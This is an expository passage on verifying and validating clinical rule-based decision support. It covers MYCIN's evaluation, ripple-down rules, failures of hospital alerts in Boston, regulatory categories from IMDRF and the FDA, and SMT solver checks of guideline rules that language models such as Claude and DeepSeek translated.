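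The correction could also affect other patients, because the new rule supplies a family, and so switches off Rule 184, for anyone with this kind of blood infection, a sample from a sterile site, and bacteria that entered through the gut. Some of those patients may really have *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS reran only the case at hand, and Davis acknowledges that he had "considered only briefly" how a new rule affects the rest of the knowledge base. One obstacle was that MYCIN's rules carried numerical weights, and it was unclear, as with CADIAG-2, what should count as an inconsistency between weighted rules.

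The proposed third condition has a similar weakness. TEIRESIAS derived it from patterns in the existing rules, so it helps only if those rules are a good guide. Davis warns that if they are not, the program may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

### Ripple-down rules: corrections that stay where the expert made them

A method called ripple-down rules reduces side effects by limiting where each correction applies. The Australian computer scientist Paul Compton and his colleagues developed it after several years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, they had noticed that experts never explained how they reached a judgment but instead justified it, and that the justification varied with the context. A rule that a doctor states while looking at one patient may therefore be sound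 in that context and false elsewhere, so the method stores the context with the rule.

One example is a laboratory that adds comments to thyroid test results. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, and thyroxine is the main hormone the gland produces. Patients with an underactive thyroid take thyroxine tablets.

| Patient | TSH | Thyroxine in blood | Takes thyroxine tablets | Correct comment |
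| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eva | high | low | no | Underactive thyroid |
| Omar | high | normal | yes | Tablet dose may be too low |
| Lena | high | normal | no | Mildly underactive thyroid |

The laboratory writes its first rule for Eva, which gives the comment "underactive thyroid" if TSH is high. The program stores her case with the rule. When Omar's results arrive, the rule produces the same comment, and the pathologist rejects it. The program lists the differences between Omar and Eva: his thyroxine is normal, and he takes tablets. The pathologist chooses "takes tablets" as the condition for a new comment. The program adds this new rule as an exception to the first and stores Omar's case with it.

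The exception can't change Eva's comment, because the pathologist had to choose a condition she doesn't meet. The same holds however large the rule set becomes. Each stored case ends at its own rule, and a correction to one rule leaves the others unchanged, so it can affect only the case stored with that rule. The program checks that this case keeps its comment.

If the pathologist had chosen "thyroxine is normal" instead, the exception would also have fitted both stored cases. But when Lena's results arrived, the laboratory would have reported that her tablet dose may be too low, although she takes no tablets. With the better condition, she gets Eva's comment, which is nearly right. Checking against stored cases can't show which condition is better until Lena's case is among them.

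A conflict check would not help with the choice either. The program follows a single path through the rules and issues only the last comment that applies, so it never issues two contradictory comments on one report.

The laboratory of St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used ripple-down rules in PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on chemical tests. PEIRS went into routine use with about 200 rules. After nine months it had more than 950, covering thyroid tests, blood gases and some other groups of tests. It eventually reached about 2,000. A pathologist maintained the rules as part of the normal working day and needed no programming skills.

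PEIRS is good evidence that one busy expert can build a large rule set by correcting mistakes, but the quality of the rules depended on which mistakes the expert noticed. Pathologists checked PEIRS's comments before using them, but if a rule was based on a misconception the pathologist also held, the comment looked right and went uncorrected.

In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to direct the expert's attention to doubtful cases. Their program warns the expert if any value in a case is outside the range seen in earlier cases that followed the same path through the rules. If every earlier patient who reached Omar's rule was between 40 and 70 years old, a child on thyroxine tablets who reached it would trigger a warning. Lena might not, because each of her values could be within the ranges already seen even though the combination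 is new.

Beamtree sells RippleDown, a later system based on the method. Beamtree (2023) reports that 185 RippleDown knowledge bases in 12 laboratories processed more than 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The laboratories released 85.4 percent of the reports, about 6.4 million, without a manual check. The company's figure shows how much work the rules save, but it does not measure their accuracy. RippleDown holds back a report if it does not recognize the pattern of results or if a pathologist has written a rule that such results need checking. If nobody has written that rule, a report with a wrong comment can count toward the 85.4 percent.

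### Revising rules learned from patient records

*Data-driven knowledge acquisition, validation, and transformation into HL7 Arden Syntax* (Hussain, Afzal and colleagues, 2015) describes how physicians at a cancer hospital in Lahore, Pakistan, revised rules for treating mouth cancer that came from a learning algorithm. The algorithm produced a decision tree from the records of 1,229 patients. Each path through the tree leads from a patient's characteristics, such as the stage of the tumor, to a treatment that doctors at the hospital tended to give. Separately, a team of physicians converted the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centers, into a second tree.

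The physicians then built a final tree from paths of the first one. To be accepted, a path had to:

- predict the treatment correctly for more than half of the patients;
- not conflict with the guideline tree; and
- either match a path in the guideline tree or come with evidence that the treatment works.

A physician could still edit a path after accepting it, for example by adding a follow-up treatment, and the procedure did not require anyone to retest the edited path. *Guideline-enabled data driven clinical knowledge model for the treatment of oral cavity*, a 2019 preprint by Hussain, Afzal and colleagues, shows how this could go wrong. A physician might add surgery and radiotherapy for palliative patients, for whom the guideline recommends follow-up without further treatment.

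#### What the team proved

To close this gap, the team described the trees and the editing procedure in Z, a specification language based on set theory and first-order logic. They derived two main results:

- The final tree has at least one starting state that satisfies every constraint in the specification, so the constraints do not contradict one another.
- If an edited path meets certain preconditions, adding it to a valid tree produces another valid tree.

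The preconditions became nine criteria that every edited path must now meet. For example, the path must still conform to the guideline tree and use only findings and treatments that exist at the hospital, and someone must measure its accuracy again on patient data. If the tree starts out valid and every new path meets the criteria, the tree stays valid however many paths the physicians add.

"Valid" here means that the tree satisfies the specification, which covers the tree's form, its agreement with the guideline and its accuracy in predicting treatments. The specification doesn't cover what happens to patients, so a path that matched the guideline and agreed with 51 percent of doctors' past decisions could be valid even if the treatment shortened lives.

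The formal work exposed a real flaw in the procedure. The team wanted every path to conform to the guideline but had allowed edits that broke this requirement. Physicians devised four example edits that the old procedure accepts and the new one rejects. Because these examples were invented, they do not show how often physicians had made a path depart from the guideline in practice.

Two co-authors, both radiation oncologists who had worked at the Lahore hospital, helped validate the clinical interpretation of the results. The preprint mentions no review by outside experts. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that if the design omits or misunderstands essential medical context, formal verification may not reveal the error.

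#### What the accuracy figures measure

In *Acquiring guideline-enabled data driven clinical knowledge model using formally verified refined knowledge*, the published version of the preprint, Afzal, Malik and colleagues (2020) report that the final tree was 72.57 percent accurate on 1,229 patients. A tree standing in for an older method reached 69.7 percent. Accuracy here means agreement with the treatments in the hospital's records, so the final tree disagreed with the doctors on about 337 patients.

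These are probably the same patients whose records the algorithm learned from. The preprint describes the cases as new, but there are exactly as many of them as there were patients in the training data, and it cites the 2015 paper for details on the original tree's 71 percent accuracy on them. A tree usually classifies the records it was built from more accurately than other records.

The 2015 paper also tested the trees on 739 other patients, and agreement with the doctors was much lower. The original tree agreed with them in 59.0 percent of cases, and the version that physicians had revised against the guideline agreed in 53.0 percent. The revision lowered agreement by six percentage points, or about 44 patients.

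That loss does not show that the revision was a mistake. The revised tree would agree with doctors less often if they had sometimes departed from the guideline without good reason and the tree corrected them. But if they had departed from it for reasons the tree could not represent, such as a patient's frailty, the original tree may have been better. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing how patients fared under the two kinds of treatment, and none of the three papers reports such a comparison.

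The team also applied their acceptance criteria to the older method, and 47.8 percent of its paths failed. That method was not designed to meet these criteria, so the failure rate mostly reflects the methods' different purposes.

### Checking again after each revision

Repairing one contradiction can create another. Suppose the children's clinic adds the allergy exception to rule 3. The rules now give Tom no treatment, so a doctor writes a new one: "Patients with a middle-ear infection and a penicillin allergy get azithromycin." Azithromycin is not a penicillin, so the new rule is compatible with rules 1 and 2. But an older rule forbids azithromycin for patients with long QT syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder. The two rules contradict each other for a child with the infection, the allergy and the syndrome. Any earlier proof of consistency applies only to the rules as they were before the change.

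In classical logic, only an addition can make a consistent set of statements inconsistent. Deleting a statement leaves the set consistent, because a model of the whole set is also a model of what remains. A deletion can still open a gap in coverage, and in many rule engines it can also produce new conclusions. In Davis's example, MYCIN suggested *Pseudomonas* because he had deleted a rule about something else. With such an engine, the rules need to be checked again after every change.

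Suwa and colleagues built ONCOCIN's checker so that it could examine only the rules affected by recent changes. Davis suggested checking each rule as an expert adds it, which keeps each check small, although he still considered the problem substantial.

Suppose the clinic's doctor adds an exception for long QT syndrome and specifies another antibiotic for those children. The checker then finds no more conflicts or gaps. A colleague would rather give Tom a different drug from the start. If no rule forbids that drug, her version of the rules also passes, so the check gives neither doctor a reason to trust their own choice. They would need evidence of how children like Tom do on each drug, and experts who have read the same evidence may still disagree.

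## Testing advice on patients' cases: the MYCIN study and failures of hospital alerts

The two doctors at the children's clinic could test the advice about Tom's antibiotic in several ways. They could ask specialists which drug they would give him, wait for a laboratory to identify the bacteria and see which drug kills them, or follow many children on each drug and count how many recover. Each method compares the advice with a different reference standard, and the same advice can do well by one and badly by another.

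In the 1970s, the team behind MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, had to choose a standard for judging the program's advice. The team's chapter *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why they rejected both the laboratory's later findings and the patient's outcome as standards. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory later grows a fifth, so rare that no expert expected it. The drugs may fail, but it is hard to call the advice a mistake. Outcomes can mislead too, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover on the wrong drug. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with experts, "even if both MYCIN and the experts turned out to be wrong".

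The objection to judging advice by outcomes is strong for a single patient but much weaker for a large group. If a trial randomly assigned thousands of patients to one set of rules or another, luck would mostly cancel out, and a difference in survival would be direct evidence of clinical correctness. Such a trial is slow and expensive, and exposes patients to untested advice. Comparing the program with experts is a reasonable first step, but it cannot reveal an error that the experts share.

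### Ten patients with meningitis

In two early tests, each on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood, experts approved about 75 percent of MYCIN's advice. The team was disappointed because it had wanted at least 90 percent before letting doctors use the program. But the experts knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Nobody knew how the same experts would have rated a human specialist.

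*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) solved both problems with a blinded comparison. The task was to choose drugs for acute meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, before the laboratory had identified the cause.

1. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. At least one was bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous.
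2. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment that the patients had actually received served as a tenth prescription.
3. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the 100 prescriptions. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written which prescription, or that a program had written any.

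| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five of the eight judges | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
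| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, and the five specialists averaged 55.5 percent. The ten prescribers' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, but MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings. Each case supplied eight ratings, so replacing one case could have put that specialist ahead. The study is good evidence that MYCIN's advice on hard meningitis cases was about as acceptable as a specialist's, but weak evidence that it was better.

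The last column shows whether the drugs would work against the cause that the laboratory eventually found, a standard that the team had considered unsuitable by itself. MYCIN's drugs met it in all ten cases, including the three in which fewer than five judges approved of its prescription. In each of those three, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone. For one of the patients, four judges would have done the same, while the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the bacteria.

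The two standards also rank the human prescribers differently. Specialist 5 missed no treatable cause and still got the lowest rating of the five, while Specialist 1 missed one and got the highest. The judges also considered other likely causes and the harm done by unnecessary drugs, which the laboratory result does not reflect. A program that prescribed every available drug to every patient would therefore have a perfect score in the last column. The county hospital's doctors covered every cause partly by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, though one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

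Two members of the MYCIN team, Clancey and Cooper, also varied the weights attached to the program's rules over a wide range. Its decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed, so the content of the rules evidently mattered more than the exact weights. This may help explain how CADIAG-2 could diagnose well with weights that contradicted one another, though nobody ran this experiment on CADIAG-2.

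### When the judges disagree

In 1979 a graduate student, Reed Letsinger, analyzed how much the eight judges had agreed. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, the judges reached no two-thirds majority for either "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Two judges picked at random agreed on a prescription 59.1 percent of the time.

That is worse than it sounds. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5 percent. If two judges accepted prescriptions at this rate but decided by lottery, they would agree with probability

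0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50.

The specialists' actual agreement was only about nine percentage points higher.

Letsinger looked for a pattern in the disagreement and found very little. It was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, and the stricter judges did not cause it, though there were faint signs of rival schools of thought. Some judges contradicted themselves. Judges rejected a prescription identical to their own 15 times, and 22 times a judge rated identical prescriptions for one patient differently. They were probably considering doses, which the instructions had told them to ignore. Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine cases.

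Letsinger also treated the judges' own prescriptions as if other people had written them, and found that the remaining judges accepted them 69.9 percent of the time on average. Half of the judges scored higher than any of the ten prescribers, although they may have had an unfair advantage, because they could have read the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Even so, these leading experts averaged well below the original target of 90 percent, which by this measure was probably out of reach for anyone.

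With such a reference standard, "correct" can mean at most that experts accept a program's advice as readily as they accept other experts' advice. An agreement rate, such as CADIAG-2's 90 percent agreement with physicians' diagnoses, is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second physician would have agreed with the same diagnoses.

Experts who disagree can also produce contradictory rules. Suppose the MYCIN team had asked all eight judges for rules. For a patient like the one above, four would have contributed "give penicillin alone" and four "give penicillin and chloramphenicol". A checker would report a conflict. Deleting either rule would make the knowledge base consistent, but half of the experts would reject its advice for that patient.

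### The thyroid alert that stopped appearing

Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to frequent updates. In one case, the recommended treatment had appeared only in recent journals. But updates can break rules that used to work, so *The Problem of Evaluation* advises developers to keep a library of old cases and rerun them after every change.

Hospitals now run hundreds of rules for years while other people change the software and data around those rules. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors alerts, reminders and advice.

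The first failure concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often causes an underactive thyroid and sometimes an overactive one. The hospital wanted these patients to have a yearly TSH test to check the thyroid. Its rule was:

*If a patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year and has had no TSH test in the past year, suggest one.*

The program recognized amiodarone by a code number. In November 2009 the code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them, but it never appeared for patients who started later. Because the rule applies only after a year on the drug, the change had no visible effect until late 2010. The number of alerts then gradually fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

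In February 2013 Wright was demonstrating the system to outsiders and chose this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, three years and three months after the failure began. During that time the alert appeared 23,519 times. The researchers estimated from the periods before and after the failure that it should have appeared 33,293 times. About 9,774 alerts, or 29 percent, were therefore missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, since one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly.

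The rules remained consistent throughout. The program applied the thyroid rule in this form: "for every patient p, if p has had drug code 40 for at least a year and no TSH test in the past year, suggest a TSH test for p". Nobody changed this rule or any other, so every model of the rules in October 2009 was still a model in December. A patient with code 7099 does not meet the rule's condition, so the rule is true of that patient whether or not the program suggests a test, and adding the patient's record produces no contradiction.

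A search for gaps like ONCOCIN's would probably have found nothing either. Its table would have rows for patients with and without code 40, and patients who are not on amiodarone need no thyroid alert.

To find the fault by logic, a program would need two more statements: that everyone who has taken amiodarone for a year without a recent test gets the suggestion, and that code 7099 means amiodarone. It could then identify the patients the rule leaves out. But the information in the second statement never reached the people responsible for the rule.

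### Extra alerts and missing alerts

After this discovery, the researchers drew graphs of how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared, and investigated three more failures.

| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about gender and smoking to the rule but left their values blank. | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
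| All alerts | A software upgrade changed the code that processes reminders. | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside service stopped listing any drugs as aspirin-like. | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The program treated the blank conditions in the lead rule as false, so the rule applied to no child, and the rule set was again consistent. This time a logical check could have found the fault. CHECK, the Lockheed program, looked for conditions that nothing could satisfy. A requirement that some child meet the rule's conditions, like Moser and Adlassnig's, would have produced a contradiction. Either check would work only if the formalization specified that a blank counts as false, and the hospital's rule language did not define how to treat blanks. Rerunning an old case of a two-year-old without a lead test would have been a simpler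 way to expose the fault, but the hospital had no procedure for retesting rules that nobody meant to change.

The upgrade did not change the rules, but it damaged the program that applied them. Doctors who opened the record of a healthy two-month-old boy saw reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears. A proof that the rules were consistent would still have been valid, but the software no longer gave the advice those rules called for.

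In the last case, the rule suggested a drug that prevents blood clots to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. After someone restarted a server, the outside service reported that no drug belonged to this class, so the alert appeared even for patients on aspirin. The service's report was false but consistent with the rule.

Users complained about the extra alerts almost at once, but the missing alerts went unnoticed for years because a doctor who sees no reminder has no reason to suspect there should have been one.

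The researchers also surveyed physicians who manage such systems at other hospitals in the United States. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93 percent) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Changed codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 sites. No respondent was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The survey went to a mailing list, and physicians who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the 93 percent is not an estimate for hospitals in general. The true figure for these 29 could also be higher, because they could report only the malfunctions they had discovered.

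Two later studies suggest that Boston was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organizations and record systems, including trouble with updated codes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine failures involving the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some that don't deliver the drug to the whole body. Some failures produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that doctors needed.

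Errors in patients' records can cause false alerts even when every rule and code is right. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* gave the example of itching, a side effect of opioids that someone had long ago recorded as an allergy. Every new opioid order then triggered an allergy warning that the doctor had to dismiss.

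### Whether the missing tests mattered

Wright and colleagues counted alerts but did not follow the patients, so nobody knows whether the amiodarone failure harmed anyone. Other studies suggest that it could have. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* covers 1,306 patients who started long-term treatment. Of these, 17.3 percent had no recorded thyroid test within 18 months. Among the rest, 18.1 percent developed an underactive thyroid and 7.3 percent an overactive one. In *Amiodarone-related thyroid dysfunction and associated outcomes in patients with heart failure*, patients who developed a thyroid disorder had a 30 percent higher risk of dying or being hospitalized with heart failure within a year. This association does not show how much of the risk an earlier test would have removed.

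The Australian study also cites international guidelines that recommend a thyroid test before treatment and every six months afterward. The Boston alert appeared only after a year, so by that standard it would have come late for many patients even when it worked as intended.

To learn whether an alert helps, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors see it with similar patients whose doctors do not. They also have to choose carefully what to count. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* lists a trial in Quebec that compared two forms of computer support for prescribing and counted prescribing problems. It also lists a French trial that tested computer support for dosing a drug against transplant rejection and counted treatment failures. Fewer treatment failures benefit patients directly, but fewer prescribing problems can simply mean that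 doctors followed the program's rules more often, which is good for patients only if the rules are right.

### What regulators ask for

Medical-device regulators divide the evidence along similar lines. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national authorities, set out three categories in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). The document applies to software with a medical purpose, and its diagram of such software includes a knowledge base, rules and an inference engine. Here are the three categories, with the thyroid alert as an example:

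| Category | Question | Accepted evidence | What it would mean for the thyroid alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid clinical association | Does the output correspond to the medical condition in question? | Guidelines, published research or new studies | Amiodarone can damage the thyroid, and a TSH test helps to detect this. |
| Analytical validation | Does the software process its input correctly? | Tests against the specification, and evidence that the specification fits users' needs | The alert appears for every patient who should trigger it, and for no others. |
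| Clinical validation | Does using the output achieve its purpose in the intended patients, during actual care? | Studies of the same use, or of a different use if the developer can justify the comparison | Doctors order the test, find thyroid disease earlier, and patients benefit. |

A consistency proof contributes only to analytical validation, and it covers only part of that, as the changed drug code shows. Despite its name, analytical validation includes most of what software engineers call verification.

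IMDRF defines a clinically meaningful result as a positive effect on the health of a person or population, but some of the measures it suggests are less demanding. One is sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the software identifies. Someone else has to decide who has the condition, and if that is a panel like the eight meningitis judges, the panel's disagreements affect the measure. Another suggested measure, the number of patients who must be treated for one of them to benefit, depends on what happens to patients.

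Regulators have built on the document, though it is not law. The European Commission's guidance on clinical evidence for medical software takes some of its concepts into account, and a draft on diagnostic tests by IMDRF (2026) keeps a parallel division into scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its guidance adopting the document, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). The agency's latest guidance on decision support, issued later that month, still refers readers to the IMDRF text.

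That guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), mostly explains which software the agency does not regulate. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals, rather than patients.
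4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Many rule-based alerts meet all four. The FDA's examples include warnings about drug allergies and reminders to order a routine blood test for people with diabetes. A reminder to test thyroid function in people on amiodarone is very similar, so the agency would probably not require clinical validation before a hospital used it.

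For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, including the results of any clinical studies, and that the software point out missing or unexpected input. A consistency proof alone would not meet these recommendations, because doctors are supposed to be able to judge how well the advice would work for their own patients. The guidance is not binding, however, and developers may make the basis of the advice reviewable in another way.

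A program like MYCIN would be a harder case. The FDA interprets the third criterion as requiring a choice of options, but does not intend to enforce its device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples of this exception is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because doctors have too little time to review the reasoning. Advice on acute meningitis would probably count as urgent, which would make the program a regulated device.

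Independent review protects patients from bad recommendations that a doctor can see, but not from an alert that fails to appear, since the doctor then has nothing to review. The FDA warns that people who rely on automation may fail to act because nothing prompted them. IMDRF encourages developers to monitor their software's performance after release, and Wright and colleagues recommend tracking how often each alert appears. Such monitoring would have shown the sudden stop in lead alerts within days. The amiodarone alert would have looked normal for a year, and its later decline was gradual enough to be mistaken for a change in prescribing.

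## Rules translated by language models and checked by solvers

Boston's alert for lead tests failed for 850 days because no child could meet its conditions. Before a hospital installs a rule, a program can check whether any patient could meet the rule's conditions. In *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019) ran this check on seven public decision-support files. The files use a format defined by HL7, which sets standards for health data.

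### One impossible condition in seven files

The team used Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a solver decides whether a formula can be true while certain symbols keep their usual meaning. With the theory of arithmetic, the meanings of "18" and "at least" are fixed, and the solver can vary only the unknowns, such as the patient's age. If the formula can be true, the solver can return an example that makes it true, such as a patient aged 30. If not, it can list a group of statements that cannot all be true together.

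Each file contains actions, such as ordering a drug, and the conditions for carrying them out. The team's program translated the conditions for Z3, which took less than a fifth of a second per file to look for a patient who could meet them. Six files passed. The seventh contained a rule with this condition:

age ≤ 18 and age ≥ 50

No patient can meet the rule's condition, so the rule would never have applied. Its author probably meant ages 18 to 50 and reversed both inequality signs, but Z3 would also accept a range of 18 to 80. It would even accept a rule for patients aged 5,000, because the file format had no explicit way to limit ages to a human lifespan.

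Seven files are too few to estimate how common such faults are. The check also left out the actions, so it could not have detected a conflict between one rule that orders a drug and another that forbids it.

The translation for the solver can contain errors too. One condition covers adults with heart failure who have never reacted badly to ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. The printed translation defines "the patient's list of reactions has an entry" as "something is equal to the first item on the list". In Z3, even an empty list has some value as its first item, so every patient counts as having had a reaction and nobody can meet the condition. The printed code would therefore make Z3 reject a sensible rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report a fault only in the file with the impossible age, so they probably didn't run the code as printed.

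### Three stages and the errors they pass on

The HL7 files were already in a formal language, but most guidelines exist only as prose. The Protocure team spent more than a person-year formalizing and verifying two of them. Researchers now have language models write the first version of the rules, usually in a process like this:

| Stage | Errors it can catch | Errors it passes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
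| A language model translates the text, and software checks the form of the rules. | Malformed rules, and sentences that do not fit into a rule | Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning |
| A solver checks the rules, or tests an answer against them. | Contradictions, impossible conditions, and answers that do not follow from the rules | Misreadings that contradict nothing |
| An expert compares the rules with the text. | Missing conditions, wrong drugs and wrong numbers | Differences the expert overlooks, and mistakes in the guideline itself |

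*MedGuideX* (2026) describes a system that turns guideline recommendations into decision trees and then into short computer programs. The system discards recommendations that cannot be written as a condition and an action. It checks that each program runs and matches its tree, but a program can pass both tests even if the tree misrepresents the guideline.

### An "or" translated as "and"

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends considering an urgent CT scan for pancreatic cancer in people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have any of seven other problems: diarrhea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation or new diabetes. The correct rule is:

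*If age ≥ 60 and weight loss and (diarrhea or back pain or ... or new diabetes), consider an urgent CT scan.*

Suppose a language model writes "and" between the seven problems instead of "or". Ruth is 67, has lost weight and has back pain. Under the correct rule her doctor should consider a scan, but under the mistranslated rule she would need all seven problems to qualify.

Seven problems that may each be present or absent make 2^7 = 128 combinations. The correct rule applies to 127 of them, and the mistranslated rule applies to one. Patients in this age group with weight loss therefore get the wrong advice for 126 of the 128 combinations.

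A consistency check cannot reveal this mistake. Anyone with all seven problems has at least one of them, so the mistranslated rule follows from the correct one. Every model of the correct rules is therefore also a model of the mistranslated rules, so if the correct rules are consistent, the mistranslated rules are too. The same is true whenever a translation makes a rule apply to fewer patients. If the translation had instead dropped the seven problems, the rule would apply to more patients and might contradict another rule, which a solver could detect.

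If someone supplies a correct formal version, a solver can find the mistake by testing whether the translation and the correct version entail each other. A patient like Ruth shows that they differ. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) uses these two-way checks to label translations as right or wrong. A language model trained on the labels then scores new translations by comparing them with the original text. This requires no correct formal version, but the score is an estimate rather than a proof.

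Another approach is to translate the same text several times. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this to the requirements for medical-device software and treats disagreement between translations as a sign that the text is ambiguous. This would expose the error in Ruth's rule if at least one translation got the "or" right.

Training can also improve the translations. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained a small language model to write programs for Z3 and revise them using the solver's feedback, which raised the model's accuracy on 37 benchmarks from 85.6 to 97.0 percent. The team assessed the quality of the programs separately, since a solver can run a program without error even if it misstates the problem.

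### Cancer guidelines translated by Claude

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to translate NICE's guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programming, a logical language. Claude first listed the medical terms, then defined the relations between them, then wrote the rules. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original sentence.

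Every rule was well formed and the rules were consistent, but the clinicians rated only 54.8 percent of the lung cancer translations completely correct. The rest included sentences for which Claude had written no rule. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent" or the disease for which a patient needs surveillance. Claude rarely invented content. When Claude wrote the rules in a single step, the clinicians rated 58.2 percent completely correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

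The pancreatic cancer translations were better, but the prompt contained six worked examples from that guidance, so the lung cancer result is the fairer test. One of the six was the CT recommendation from Ruth's case. Claude translated it correctly, requiring "at least 1" of the seven problems and an age of at least 60. The researchers' own version in the prompt mistakenly required an age above 60, which leaves out people who are exactly 60. That error also narrows the rule, so it could not have caused a contradiction.

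The team then tried the pancreatic rules on 20 written case descriptions. Claude extracted the facts from each description, and a solver determined which rules applied. Of the 77 rule applications that clinicians expected, the program produced 59, plus 7 they did not expect. These counts give the paper's reported F1 score of 82.5 percent, which combines missed and unexpected results in one measure.

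Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to facts that Claude missed or added when reading the descriptions, not to the rules. Missing facts are especially dangerous in answer set programming, which assumes that anything unrecorded is false. If a record does not mention jaundice, the program gives the advice for patients without jaundice.

The expected results came from clinicians' reading of the guidance, so the test measured agreement with NICE, not whether the advice helps patients. The researchers do not consider the system ready for clinical use and expect expert review to remain necessary.

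### Conflicts among twelve guidelines

Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, compared guidelines with one another. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 to translate drug recommendations into rules from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys excrete glucose. An author with expertise in medicine and data science checked 565 rules, counting only exact matches with the text as correct, and 80.1 percent met this standard.

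In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, DeepSeek had left out a condition that was clear only from the context. For example, a recommendation in a section on treating type 2 diabetes could become a rule that also applied to patients without diabetes. The omission makes a rule too broad, so it can create false conflicts.

After correcting the rules by hand, Xie and Du used Z3 to look for pairs that gave conflicting advice:

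| How the two rules' conditions relate | Pairs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They describe the same patients. | 37 | Continue or stop the drug in patients with almost no kidney function |
| One group contains the other. | 115 | Avoid metformin when kidney function is low, or forbid it when function is very low |
| The groups overlap. | 2,442 | Recommend the drug for diabetes with kidney disease, but forbid it for low blood pressure with symptoms |

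The last example has the same form as the two rules about drug A. A doctor would probably treat low blood pressure as an exception to the recommendation, not as evidence that one guideline is wrong. The large number of overlapping pairs therefore shows that the rules omit many exceptions, not that the guidelines contain thousands of medical errors. The 37 pairs about the same patients are more likely to reflect real disagreement.

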